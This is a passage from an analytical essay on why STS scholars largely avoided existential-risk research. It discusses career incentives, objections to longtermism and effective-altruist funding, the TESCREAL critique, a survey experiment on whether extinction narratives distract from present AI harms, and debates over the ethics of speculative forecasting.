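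Price writes about scientists, but the trap he describes should work differently on STS scholars. Bloor's rule of impartiality lets them study a disreputable belief without endorsing it. A sociologist could have studied existential-risk researchers this way and published the result as ordinary STS. The scholars risking their reputations would mainly have been those who wanted to help estimate or reduce the dangers.

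Science fiction may have hurt the reputation of AI risk among academics. In the preface to their 2020 report, Critch and Krueger suggest four reasons why so few people had written technical work on extinction from AI. One is that science fiction first made the idea popular and recent press coverage still drew on it, which may have put some academics off. They cite no survey of those academics. They also point out that most work relevant to existential safety applies to smaller problems too, so researchers tend to present it as work on those problems. A computer scientist could therefore contribute without mentioning extinction.

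The situation that preface describes has since changed. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that AI safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in academic computer science. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years.

### Hot and cold searches

The philosopher Adrian Currie, another member of the Cambridge centre, explained scientists' caution without relying on stigma. His paper *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, presented at the 2017 workshop, distinguishes "cold" searches from "hot" ones. In a cold search, researchers methodically try solutions close to what they already expect to work, while in a hot search they jump to distant ones. Most people asked to continue the series 1, 3, 5, 7 say 9 because they expect odd numbers. Someone willing to look further might try 11, since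 1 followed by the odd primes begins the same way.

Currie argues that modern science rewards cold searches. He builds on the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who traces this to the professionalisation of science in the nineteenth century, competitive grants awarded through peer review after the Second World War, and the growth of large laboratories. Scientists now need their peers' approval to get money and publish, and the head of a large laboratory who pursues a strange idea risks the careers of everyone working there. Currie cites a *Nature* editorial which reported that only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students will get a permanent university post. People facing those odds tend to choose safe topics.

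Interdisciplinary work is a relatively risky career choice. The most respected journals in a discipline mostly publish on its core subjects, so interdisciplinary papers go to journals that do less for a career. University departments also tend to encourage work on these core subjects. Researchers who make the extra effort to work with another field can therefore end up worse off than colleagues who don't.

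Currie thinks cold searches are efficient when a good solution lies near what researchers already know, but existential risks seldom meet that condition. Many have no precedent, so there is little evidence for building a model. They involve systems whose parts interact in ways that are hard to separate. An extreme solar flare, for example, would knock out satellites, and the damage would spread through trade, transport, health and communications. Researchers also do not know whether their list of dangers is complete. Currie concludes that a science of existential risk needs hot searches and that its incentives should encourage them. He calls a science "well-adapted" when its incentives suit its problems.

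Currie's argument is informal. He does not measure how adventurous any field is, and he calls his list of the causes of conservatism speculative and surely incomplete. But he points out that a community can search widely even if each member is cautious, as long as the members start from different places. STS scholars would therefore have widened existential-risk research just by doing STS within it. Currie also recommends studying unprecedented events through partial analogies with past ones, and STS scholars had many case studies to draw them from.

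### The people who moved anyway

If these incentives explained the absence of STS, they should also have kept out computer scientists and philosophers, but both entered existential-risk research. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered AI alignment and the people who worked on it "very fringe", and Saphra compared academics' suspicion to what one feels towards a religious recruiter.

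Those who entered the field seem to have protected their careers by doing work that counted in two fields at once. Currie's paper on existential risk appeared in a journal in his own discipline, *Studies in History and Philosophy of Science*, in a special issue he edited. He told CRASSH, in *Meet the researcher Adrian Currie*, that real engagement across disciplines was often extremely difficult, although he had found plenty of room for it at the Cambridge centre. He was then leaving for a lectureship at Exeter, in a department of sociology, philosophy and anthropology. Krueger works on extinction risk from AI, but according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute where he trained, his research covers subjects such as robustness and how AI systems learn, which other computer scientists value for their own reasons.

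These are two successes, and people who tried to cross and then left academia are harder to find. But STS scholars could have used the same method, and some nearly did. Vogel co-wrote an article on biological weapons for an STS journal, which would count towards an STS career as much as an article on any other technology. The job market did not prevent her colleagues from writing about extinction in the same journals.

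The difference in numbers may partly reflect the size of the fields. The 2016 survey that Critch and Krueger cite went to 1,634 people who had published machine-learning research in a single year. About as many people attend the STS society's whole annual meeting, and machine learning is only one part of computer science. If, hypothetically, one scholar in 500 in every field took up existential risk, about three people at the STS meeting would do so. At anything close to that rate, a handful of STS scholars spread over two decades would be easy to miss, even if they were no more reluctant than scholars in other fields.

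Career incentives also mainly affect people who need a job. Price already held a chair at Cambridge when he helped to found the centre, and Rees was one of the best-known astronomers in Britain, so neither risked much by working on a flaky subject. STS had professors with the same security, but none of them helped to found the institutes at Oxford or Cambridge. They may have had other interests or objected to what existential-risk researchers were trying to do.

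## Objections to longtermism and to effective-altruist money

Critics have kept away from existential-risk research for two political reasons they give themselves, the longtermist ethics of many of its researchers and the sources of its money. The two objections are independent, since a longtermist can worry about depending on a few rich donors, and someone who rejects longtermism can still think those donors have paid for good research.

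### A sum about the far future

Longtermists usually argue from expected value, which means multiplying the value of an outcome by the probability that it will happen. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential-risk research by two people then working in it, cite a low estimate by Jason Matheney of how many people could still come to exist if humanity never leaves Earth. The estimate is 10¹⁶, or ten million billion. Suppose that a project would reduce the probability of extinction by one in a million. Its value in expected lives is then:

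10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰

That is ten billion lives, more than the roughly eight billion people now alive. A programme certain to save a million people from malaria would be worth one ten-thousandth as much. Other estimates of the future population are far larger. Bostrom has suggested that descendants who settled much of the universe could run 10⁵⁸ happy simulated minds. With that figure, even reducing the risk by one in 10⁴⁸ would be worth ten billion lives, and nobody could ever check whether a project had made so small a difference.

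The sum depends on assumptions that many people would reject. It assumes that a life that may never begin counts as much as one already under way, that tiny probabilities can be taken at face value, and that humanity would last a very long time after avoiding the danger in question. At ten billion births a century, humanity would need 100 million years to produce 10¹⁶ people. With a one in 1,000 chance of extinction each century, humanity would last 1,000 centuries on average. About 10¹³ people would then live, and the project would be worth ten million lives, a thousandth of the first figure.

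Longtermists can reply that the risk will fall once humanity has survived its present dangers and reached what Toby Ord calls "existential security". But the large figure then depends on a prediction about how safely people will manage technology for millions of years. An STS scholar who has spent a decade studying how one laboratory manages technology would have good reason to doubt that anyone can make such a prediction.

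Leaving out future generations makes the sum much smaller, but still large enough to matter. For the eight billion people alive today, a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk is worth 8,000 expected lives. If a health charity could save a life for $5,000 (a figure chosen only for illustration), saving 8,000 people would cost $40 million. Anyone who could buy the reduction for less than that would have a good reason to do so. Counting all 10¹⁶ people would raise the acceptable price to $50 trillion.

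Longtermism therefore greatly increases how much its supporters should be willing to give up to prevent extinction. Cremer and Kemp write that there is a strong case for people with different theories of value to care about extinction. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause. They see no comparably good case that most of these theories support longtermism.

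### Present injustice

The critics worry mainly that the longtermist calculation could justify neglecting people alive today. Cremer and Kemp object that it can rank a small reduction in existential risk above saving millions of people now, and that longtermists have no principled guidance on when living people should come first. They quote Bostrom's 2002 description of past catastrophes as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In a later paper, Bostrom contrasted efficient philanthropy with "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy".

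Some critics make the same complaint on behalf of poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) accepts that existential risks deserve some attention but questions treating them as the most important kind of risk. One of its authors had earlier argued that rich parties in the global North invoke future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering. The article points to misinformation campaigns in Kenya, which did damage before large language models existed.

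Another objection concerns how effective altruism measures benefits, and it would apply even to donors who never thought about the far future. A post on OUPblog argues that effective altruists favour benefits they can count, and so neglect social movements whose results are hard to measure. Its examples include groups that provide healthy vegan food in underserved communities and sanctuaries for animals rescued from industrial farms. The post also says that effective altruism diverts funds from such movements, which is harder to establish because it depends on what the donors would otherwise have done with their money. A technology investor who stopped funding AI research might give to a food project or an opera house, or keep the money.

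In AI, critics have mostly objected that worrying about existential risk is a distraction. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in *Nature* in 2016 that misplaced fears about AI could send resources in the wrong direction. Calo is a law professor, but Crawford holds a post in communication and STS, so at least one scholar with a formal place in the field made this criticism early. In 2023 the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar argument in *Scientific American*. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that *Nature*'s editors told people the same year to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks.

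### A test of the distraction argument

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction talk distracts the public. They used an online survey platform to recruit 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced each sample for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

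The researchers collected real headlines about AI with their opening lines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read similar prose about different subjects. One group read five items about AI as an existential threat, a second read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter. Only the third study used all three measures, because the first results had left it unclear what people meant by "capable".

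Reading headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall. In the first study, the headlines also raised the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18, although the evidence for this was weaker in the third. In every group of the third study, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

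One result did fit the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many comparisons, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051). The third study, which had more participants, found no such fall. The results support Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

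But the critics were mostly worried about institutions, such as publications with limited pages, foundations with limited budgets, and parliamentary committees with limited time for hearings. The House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Ratings given just after reading five headlines cannot show whether policymakers were distracted. Hoes described the finding cautiously, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. Testing the institutional argument would require tracking grants or parliamentary time over several years.

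### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp's own objection is broader than distraction. They think that one moral outlook has shaped how the whole field defines and ranks dangers, and they call it the techno-utopian approach. They describe three pillars:

- **Transhumanism** is the view that it would be valuable to explore ways of living beyond present human limits, for instance as modified humans or digital minds.
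- **Total utilitarianism** is the view that the right action produces the largest total of well-being, whoever enjoys it and whenever they live.
- **Strong longtermism** adds that, at least in some situations, the far future should decide what people do.

Together, the pillars explain why Bostrom's definition covers much more than extinction. If enormous numbers of happier posthumans could exist, failing to create them is a loss on the same scale as extinction. Cremer and Kemp point out that the definition puts a nuclear war that kills everyone in the same class as a billion years of sustainable, equal human life without major technological progress. They doubt that many people would agree.

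They describe the approach as an "ideal type", a simplified model of ideas that appear in varying strengths in different works, and do not claim that everyone in the field believes all of them. To show that the approach dominates, they report that Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had a combined 1,046 citations by May 2021, compared with 24 for a 2018 paper that offered an alternative framework. They call the comparison imperfect, and Bostrom's papers also had many more years to collect citations. Their better evidence is the list of the field's best-known books, including *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*, most of which share much of the outlook.

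Their evidence that the approach is unrepresentative is weaker. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs. A 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members received 760 responses, 90 per cent of them from men, and the respondents' median age was in the early thirties. Neither survey measured what the public would say if somebody explained the ideas to them, which Cremer and Kemp say is unknown. It still seems likely that few people hold all three views.

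Cremer and Kemp say that the pillars could be true even if few people hold them. They argue that it is risky to rely on one rare view while philosophers disagree and the policies would affect everybody. They want the public to help decide which risks are worth taking. They also propose separating the study of how extinction could happen from the ethics of what future would be best. An epidemiologist could then estimate the deaths from an engineered virus without deciding whether humanity should colonise space.

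Cremer and Kemp are most worried about extreme remedies. The belief that nearly all value lies in the future could be used to justify almost any measure that protects it. Their main example is Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which considers whether humanity might need ubiquitous surveillance and policing to stop individuals from using some future technology to destroy civilisation. An authoritarian state could take over such a system. Bostrom's defenders can say that he was exploring a hypothetical case, but Cremer and Kemp reply that he published it in a policy journal and promoted the idea in a TED talk and on a popular podcast. In *Democratising Risk*, a book-chapter version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) call the general danger "response risk", the risk that a response to a threat does more harm than good.

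Their other example is AI, which Ord treats in *The Precipice* as the largest source of existential risk this century. He recommends research on how to build advanced AI safely. Cremer and Kemp ask why he did not recommend delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control, and note that existential-risk researchers seem more willing to restrict dangerous biology. They suspect this is because advanced AI is central to the techno-utopian future and dangerous virus experiments are not. This is a guess about motives, and part of the complaint is now out of date, because in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

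Much of this resembles STS. Jasanoff had long argued that experts' descriptions of the world also contain a picture of the world they want, and Cremer and Kemp find such a picture in a definition. They also accuse the field of technological determinism. But neither came from STS. The Future of Life Institute's profile *Carla Zoe Cremer* gives her field as AI forecasting. Kemp has a doctorate in international relations and used to be an economist, according to CRASSH. Cremer and Kemp's fear that politicians could use an emergency to justify exceptional powers draws on "securitisation", an idea developed by scholars of international relations.

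People from other backgrounds took up the argument. Jones and Klemperer interviewed Kemp in *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and democracy* (2022), after their journal, *Renewal*, had used his work with Cremer in an article about a group that wanted to lobby the Labour Party on long-term risks. Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher, repeats the three pillars in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), as part of a wider attack on speculation about AI. He argues that scholars of existential risk prefer to think about AI rather than disasters for which there is plenty of evidence. Most of the publications that Jehn and colleagues counted were not about AI, but their count left out the forums.

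### TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a harsher criticism. They explained in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that they coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the website. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism (the outlook of the LessWrong community), effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an early form of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to improve itself beyond human control or understanding, and modern cosmists hope that intelligent life will spread through the universe.

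DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, has a page called *The TESCREAL Bundle* that introduces the paper she and Torres published in *First Monday* in 2024. They ask why companies are spending so much on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do most of what human minds do, and trace the aim to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. One real historical link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

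Gebru and Torres argue that the racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people that drove eugenics are still common in the movement to build AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while the builders use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They recommend building systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can develop safety protocols for them.

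The origins of an idea do not show that it is wrong. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also developed regression, the statistical method that Hoes and Gilardi used to analyse their experiments, but that does not make their coefficients wrong. Bloor's rule that true and false beliefs need the same kind of explanation would also count against using an idea's history to refute it. The history can still help people find bias, for example in arguments that rank lives by intelligence. But the claim that people in the movement today hold discriminatory attitudes needs evidence about those people.

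The recommendation about defined tasks does not depend on the history. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* notes that the companies trying to build AGI do not agree on what it is, and engineers cannot easily test a machine whose purpose nobody has specified. Many existential-risk researchers worry about general-purpose systems for a similar reason, so they could agree with Gebru and Torres on this point, although the two groups disagree about almost everything else.

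### The donors

Critics of effective-altruist money start with how few people supply it. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) describes a movement that grew out of applied ethics, speculative technology and philanthropy, and whose growth owed much to newly rich people in Silicon Valley. Cremer and Kemp add that the main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that some donors also advise the institutes. Elon Musk, for example, gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million and sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board.

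Cremer and Kemp added up Open Philanthropy's grants from its online database on 1 December 2021. Since it began, the foundation had given over $37 million to projects on global catastrophic risks in general, $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $196 million to work on potential risks from AI. AI received about 59 per cent of the combined $332 million, though not all of the AI grants concerned existential risk. AI's share of the field's publications was much smaller.

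These figures are out of date. Transformer reports that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". The foundation seems to have spent more on AI in less than three years than in all the years before December 2021, though the categories may not match exactly.

Relying on a few donors can also be risky. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed a large sum to effective-altruist and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund. When his exchange went bankrupt later that year, the fund shut down too.

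According to Transformer, American federal agencies have little interest in research on AI alignment, so most organisations in the field turn to private donors. Their money therefore paid for work that might otherwise not have happened, and it gave them more influence than they have in other fields. Effective altruists supply only a small part of the world's spending on global health, so a health researcher who disagrees with them can find another funder, but this has been much harder for researchers in AI safety.

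### How funding selects people and questions

Donors can shape a field by choosing whom to fund, even if they never interfere with the work. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account of this. They use the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina's idea of an epistemic culture, meaning the shared practices by which a community decides what counts as knowledge. Knorr Cetina had used it to compare physicists with molecular biologists. Of the works discussed here, theirs is the closest to STS. Ahmed has a doctorate from Berkeley's School of Information, according to CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre, where she and her co-authors were colleagues.

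They asked how people concerned about AI safety had built and maintained a community. In a descriptive study, they examined four sites where the community recruits members or produces knowledge, and how the activities at each site reinforce those at the others.

The first site is career advice and online forums. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the forums' debates about the future. The student decides to work on AI risk, takes a job at a company that builds language models, and reads research from the same forums in the evenings. Nobody has to pressure the student, because the people offering help at each step already agree about which problem matters most.

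The second site is forecasting. A forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon makes AI safety look more urgent than other causes, and can affect which career a student chooses and which grants a donor makes. The third site is research papers, which members write, circulate and use to show newcomers what good work looks like.

The fourth is prize competitions, in which the organiser chooses the question and the judges, so entrants have a reason to answer in terms that the community accepts. Manifund, a platform for funding such projects, recently ran an essay prize with a category on managing a "coming torrent of funding". In *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, the organiser explains that share sales at Anthropic and OpenAI, along with OpenAI's new foundation, could bring effective altruism an unprecedented amount of money. An essay on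 whether the movement should accept the money would have fitted the category less well.

Transformer describes a similar pattern in technical research. Effective-altruist donors fund much of the training for new alignment researchers, including the MATS programme. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has hired people from AI companies, Coefficient Giving and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Many recent trainees have chosen mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained it more cheerfully in a 2024 paper, noting that "there is free pizza", that students need advisers and that funders need people to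 fund.

This evidence shows that the same people, money and ideas circulate through the field, but it shows less clearly that money was the cause. Donors who fear AI will look for researchers who fear it too, and those researchers would have been interested in the subject anyway. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study parallel communities in depth, so they cannot say whether AI safety is more closed than, for example, academic economics. Rejected grant applications, especially any from social scientists, would help test whether money was the cause.

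### Critics and their funders

How a field treats its critics is another test of whether its funding restricts what people can say. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer wrote that disagreeing with some of effective altruism's core assumptions had become "rather exhausting". By 2021 she and Kemp thought that much of the methodology in existential-risk research made no sense, and that effective altruists funded, populated and drove the field. They "attempted to publish" their paper, hoping to make room for other approaches. This is one participant's account, written after she had come to disagree with the movement's ideas, but she had worked at the Oxford institute and knew the people involved.

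Kemp continued to work in the field after the paper. He later co-wrote the review by Jehn and colleagues, which Open Philanthropy funded, and the 2024 version of *Democratising Risk* appeared in a book on global risk with other chapters about democracy. The foundation was evidently willing to support a project that included one of its best-known critics. That doesn't show it would fund the criticism itself, since a statistical survey of publications threatens a donor much less than an argument that the donor has too much power. Despite Kemp's later career, a young researcher with no other source of income might also conclude from Cremer's essay that criticizing donors is risky.

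The objection to longtermism explains the early years better than the objection to money does. Bostrom published the argument about enormous future populations in 2003, so STS scholars could have rejected the ethics almost from the start. They could not have been avoiding Open Philanthropy's money, because the foundation did not exist yet. STS scholars have also accepted money from the sponsors of a technology before. From 1990 the Human Genome Project set aside part of its budget for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics, and STS scholars were among those who took it.

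## Why science and technology studies criticises forecasts instead of making them

Their methods gave STS scholars another reason to stay out of existential-risk research. Existential-risk researchers have to estimate, at least roughly, how likely a disaster is so that they can compare it with other dangers. Many STS scholars would rather study such estimates than make them. They ask who produced an estimate, who believed it and what those people then did.

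### What a forecast does

This approach comes from the sociology of expectations, whose scholars formed a network in 2002, the year of Bostrom's paper. According to the Expectations Network's *About the network*, new fields such as stem cells and nanotechnology often rely on visionary claims, and the early hype often proves far out of proportion to the results. The network's members nevertheless think that expectations strongly influence which technologies prosper.

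*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) defines technological expectations as present-day representations of future technological situations and capabilities. A forecast about 2050 already has an author, an audience and perhaps a budget, so a sociologist can study it now.

Harro van Lente, one of the four editors who wrote that definition, had earlier described how a promise turns into an obligation. Suppose a chemist promises that tiny particles will one day carry drugs straight to tumours. A funder who believes this starts a programme and asks for a working particle within five years. If the chemist succeeds, the promise becomes more credible and attracts more money. If not, the chemist asks for more time or promises less. By then other people have hired staff and bought equipment because of the promise, so they have reasons to keep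 supporting it whatever the evidence.

Some forecasts come true partly because people act on them. Moore's Law, for example, began as an observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, notes in *If and Then* (2007) that the computer industry used it as a roadmap. The doubling continued because companies planned to keep up with it.

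Sociologists of expectations put off asking whether a forecast is true, partly because nobody can check it yet and partly because they follow Bloor's rule of impartiality. They study fears the same way they study hopes. Brown, writing about biotechnology, describes academics as buffeted between hype and disappointment, and between awe and loathing.

### One in ten

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a one in ten chance that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, would cause an existential catastrophe within the next century. Risk researchers and STS scholars would use that estimate very differently.

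A risk researcher would probably start by taking it apart. Suppose, purely for illustration, that machines have a one in two chance of overtaking human abilities this century, and that if they do, the chance of catastrophe is one in five:

1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10

People can now argue about each part separately. Someone who thinks such machines are almost certain to arrive this century should raise the estimate to nearly one in five. A safety technique that halved the second part would lower it to one in twenty. The researcher would also compare the result with other dangers. Ord put the risk from nuclear war at about one in 1,000, so on his figures AI is 100 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe and deserves more attention unless its risk is much harder to reduce.

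The researcher might then look for what Ord calls risk factors, which make a catastrophe more likely without being one themselves. A war between great powers is the usual example. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applies the idea to existing AI systems. It suggests, for instance, that a sense of an AI arms race could make governments less willing to cooperate on other dangers.

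An STS scholar would check whether people who cite Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI also repeat his warning about it. Ord said his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means anything from about one in 30 to three in ten. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite the estimate without the warning. One citation proves little, but MacKenzie found a similar pattern in his study of nuclear missile accuracy, where people who relied on a technology without having built it tended to be more certain about it than its builders were.

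The scholar would also look for people and money that moved because of the estimate. Students may have changed careers after reading it, or they may have already decided and cited it afterwards. The scholar would need interviews and grant files to find out. Under Bloor's rules, the scholar would have to treat a company's assurance that its AI is safe the same way, since that is also a forecast and attracts investors.

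STS scholars have begun to study expectations about AI in this way. Galanos's (2023) doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, used documents from two earlier periods of AI hype, 1960–1975 and 1980–1990, and interviews with 25 specialists in Britain. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) examined how ChatGPT became so hyped. One theme he found was a choice between apocalypse and a quasi-religious calling.

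Showing that an estimate attracted money does not show that it is too high. But people's reactions to an estimate can change the probability itself. If Ord's estimate leads talented people to work on safety, the danger may fall, and a century without a catastrophe would not prove him wrong. Fear can also increase the danger. OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 that human-level AI could do enormous damage if people built or used it incorrectly, and their company then became a leader in trying to build it. Risk researchers who ignore such reactions will get the probability wrong, but sociologists cannot estimate it by studying the reactions alone.

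### From "if" to "then"

In his paper, Nordmann explains why a scholar might refuse to discuss a distant technology at all. The paper developed from his contribution to a conference on human enhancement in Oxford in March 2006, four months after the Future of Humanity Institute opened there. He criticises Bostrom and Ord, among others.

Nordmann starts with a conditional that he considers legitimate. If people were able to conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was tantamount to murder. One can accept this without believing that the treatment is coming. In the speculative version, the "if" disappears, and anyone who doubts that research can conquer ageing within a relevant period is complicit in murder. A treatment that may never exist thus creates a duty to support research now. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional".

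Writers drop the "if" from a prediction in several ways. One is to treat the prediction as credible because people are making it. Nordmann quotes a *Guardian* article that called routine memory enhancement and brain implants within 30 years "anything but" far-fetched. Its evidence was that scientists were discussing even bolder scenarios.

Another way to forecast is to extend a curve. The draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces recorded that paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. At a similar rate of progress, the minutes suggested, they might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020. But "a similar rate" could mean a constant gain or a constant multiple, and two measurements cannot show which is right. If patients gained another 38 bits a minute every four years, they would reach about 173 bits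 a minute by 2020, or 22 letters. If their speed multiplied by 20 every four years, they would reach 1.4 million bits a minute.

Nordmann also denied that any existing trend led from spelling words by concentrating to communicating thoughts. He was right about thoughts, but the workshop's forecast has turned out better than his readers would have expected. In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported an implant that turned the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The implant picks up the brain's signals for moving the mouth, so it does not read thoughts, though this difference may matter little to a patient who wants to talk.

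A third way is to reverse the burden of proof, which Nordmann thought Bostrom and Ord did in a 2006 paper. They proposed that people who oppose both raising and lowering human intelligence should explain why the present level happens to be the best one. Nordmann objected that people who want action on global warming have to produce evidence of the threat, whereas here the sceptics had to justify themselves. He found the same reversal in Bostrom's claim that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption". In Nordmann's view, Bostrom was inferring from a lack of certainty that both outcomes were equally probable.

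I think Bostrom has the stronger argument in this exchange about AI. He concluded only that the possibility was important to consider, which doesn't require equal odds. Nordmann used human-level AI as an example of something that "remains incredible". Twenty years later, some people building AI expect it within a few years. They may be wrong, but a scholar could no longer dismiss the subject as remote.

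Nordmann then argues that ethical concern is scarce and that people should not waste it on incredible futures while real developments need it. His best example is deep-brain stimulation. Surgeons were already using implants that could change a patient's movements and mood at the flick of a switch, while ethicists debated machines controlled by thought alone. He also thinks talk of mind–machine interfaces distracts from the radio tags already going into everyday surroundings, and talk of building goods molecule by molecule distracts from the development of new materials.

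Nordmann directs the criticism "with equal force" at opponents of enhancement who write long arguments against it. By debating whether immortality would be good, they help create the impression that it is coming. On Nordmann's reasoning, refuting a forecast in detail would have made it seem more likely, which could explain why even STS scholars hostile to existential-risk research left it alone for so long.

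He also argues that people cannot intelligibly imagine themselves as something other than what they are. This argument affects only part of existential-risk research. Everybody understands what it would mean for all humans to die, but it is much harder to say what humanity would lose by never becoming posthuman, which Bostrom's definition also counts as an existential catastrophe.

Nordmann did not object in general to thinking about catastrophes. He discussed Günther Anders, who wrote about the threat of nuclear extinction, and he approved of how people approached global warming. They first checked that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthroughs, and then looked for ways to slow it.

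### Roache's reply

Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at the Future of Humanity Institute, replied in the same journal, *NanoEthics*, in 2008. She argued that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, science would advance without ethical guidance and some of the most important ethical projects would become impossible. She called speculation a red herring and argued that ethicists and scientists should concentrate on whatever would do the most to maximise what is valuable, however speculative it is.

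She also pointed out that Nordmann never attributes the remark about complicity in murder to anyone. He does quote Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, who saw no difference between preventing death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. But de Grey was not accusing sceptics of murder.

Roache is still right that people may have good reason to prepare for a very unlikely outcome if it is bad enough. But the value of preparing also depends on how much anyone can do now. For example, suppose one danger will certainly kill 10,000 people, and work done today would save 5,000 of them. A second danger has a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million, so its expected toll is one million. Work on the second danger should take priority if it could prevent 1 per cent of that toll, which is 10,000 expected lives, but not if it could prevent only 0.1 per cent, which is 1,000.

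That last percentage is often low for speculative technologies, because nobody knows how they would work. So speculation is not a red herring, even by Roache's own standard. Ethicists who want to do the most good have to ask how well they understand the technology they are preparing for.

The claim about scarce attention is partly right. An ethicist who spends a year on immortality cannot spend that year on the toxicity of nanoparticles. Nordmann did not measure whether whole fields lose attention this way, and Hoes and Gilardi later found no consistent evidence of distraction among the public.

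The slide from "if" to "then" is an error however high the stakes are, but Ord's estimate is not an example of it. A one in ten chance of catastrophe leaves a nine in ten chance of avoiding one, so catastrophe remains an "if". Nordmann's criticism applies better to people who leave out the probability and talk as if the catastrophe were on its way. Nordmann himself needs some idea of probability, because he wants ethicists to judge visions of the future by their "likelihood and merit", and they can't tell which futures are incredible without a rough forecast.

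### Critics who feed the hype

In 2021, Lee Vinsel accused critics of technology of a related fault, which he called "criti-hype". *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its sellers claim, explains this as criticism that relies on the hype around its target and adds to it. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which identifies Vinsel as a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, applied his idea to talk of AI doom.

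The paper's example is a warning from the American senator Jeff Merkley that emotion-recognition systems could help governments spot dissidents in public places with great accuracy. If the systems do not work, his warning overstated what they could do, and he could have objected instead that they would pick out the wrong people.

Vinsel also complained in 2024, according to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, that academics who publicly condemn the harms of technology often go on to study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet. Many STS scholars were already studying the future, but usually that of stem cells or nanotechnology. If Vinsel is right, a preference for the present does not fully explain why they avoided existential risk.

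The charge of criti-hype depends on a judgement about what the technology can do. Merkley's fear would be reasonable if the software were accurate. A critic who dismisses warnings about advanced AI as hype is therefore also making a forecast, usually without saying how confident they are in it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) accepts that hype sometimes leads to breakthroughs but often does not. Identifying hype does not settle whether a breakthrough will follow.

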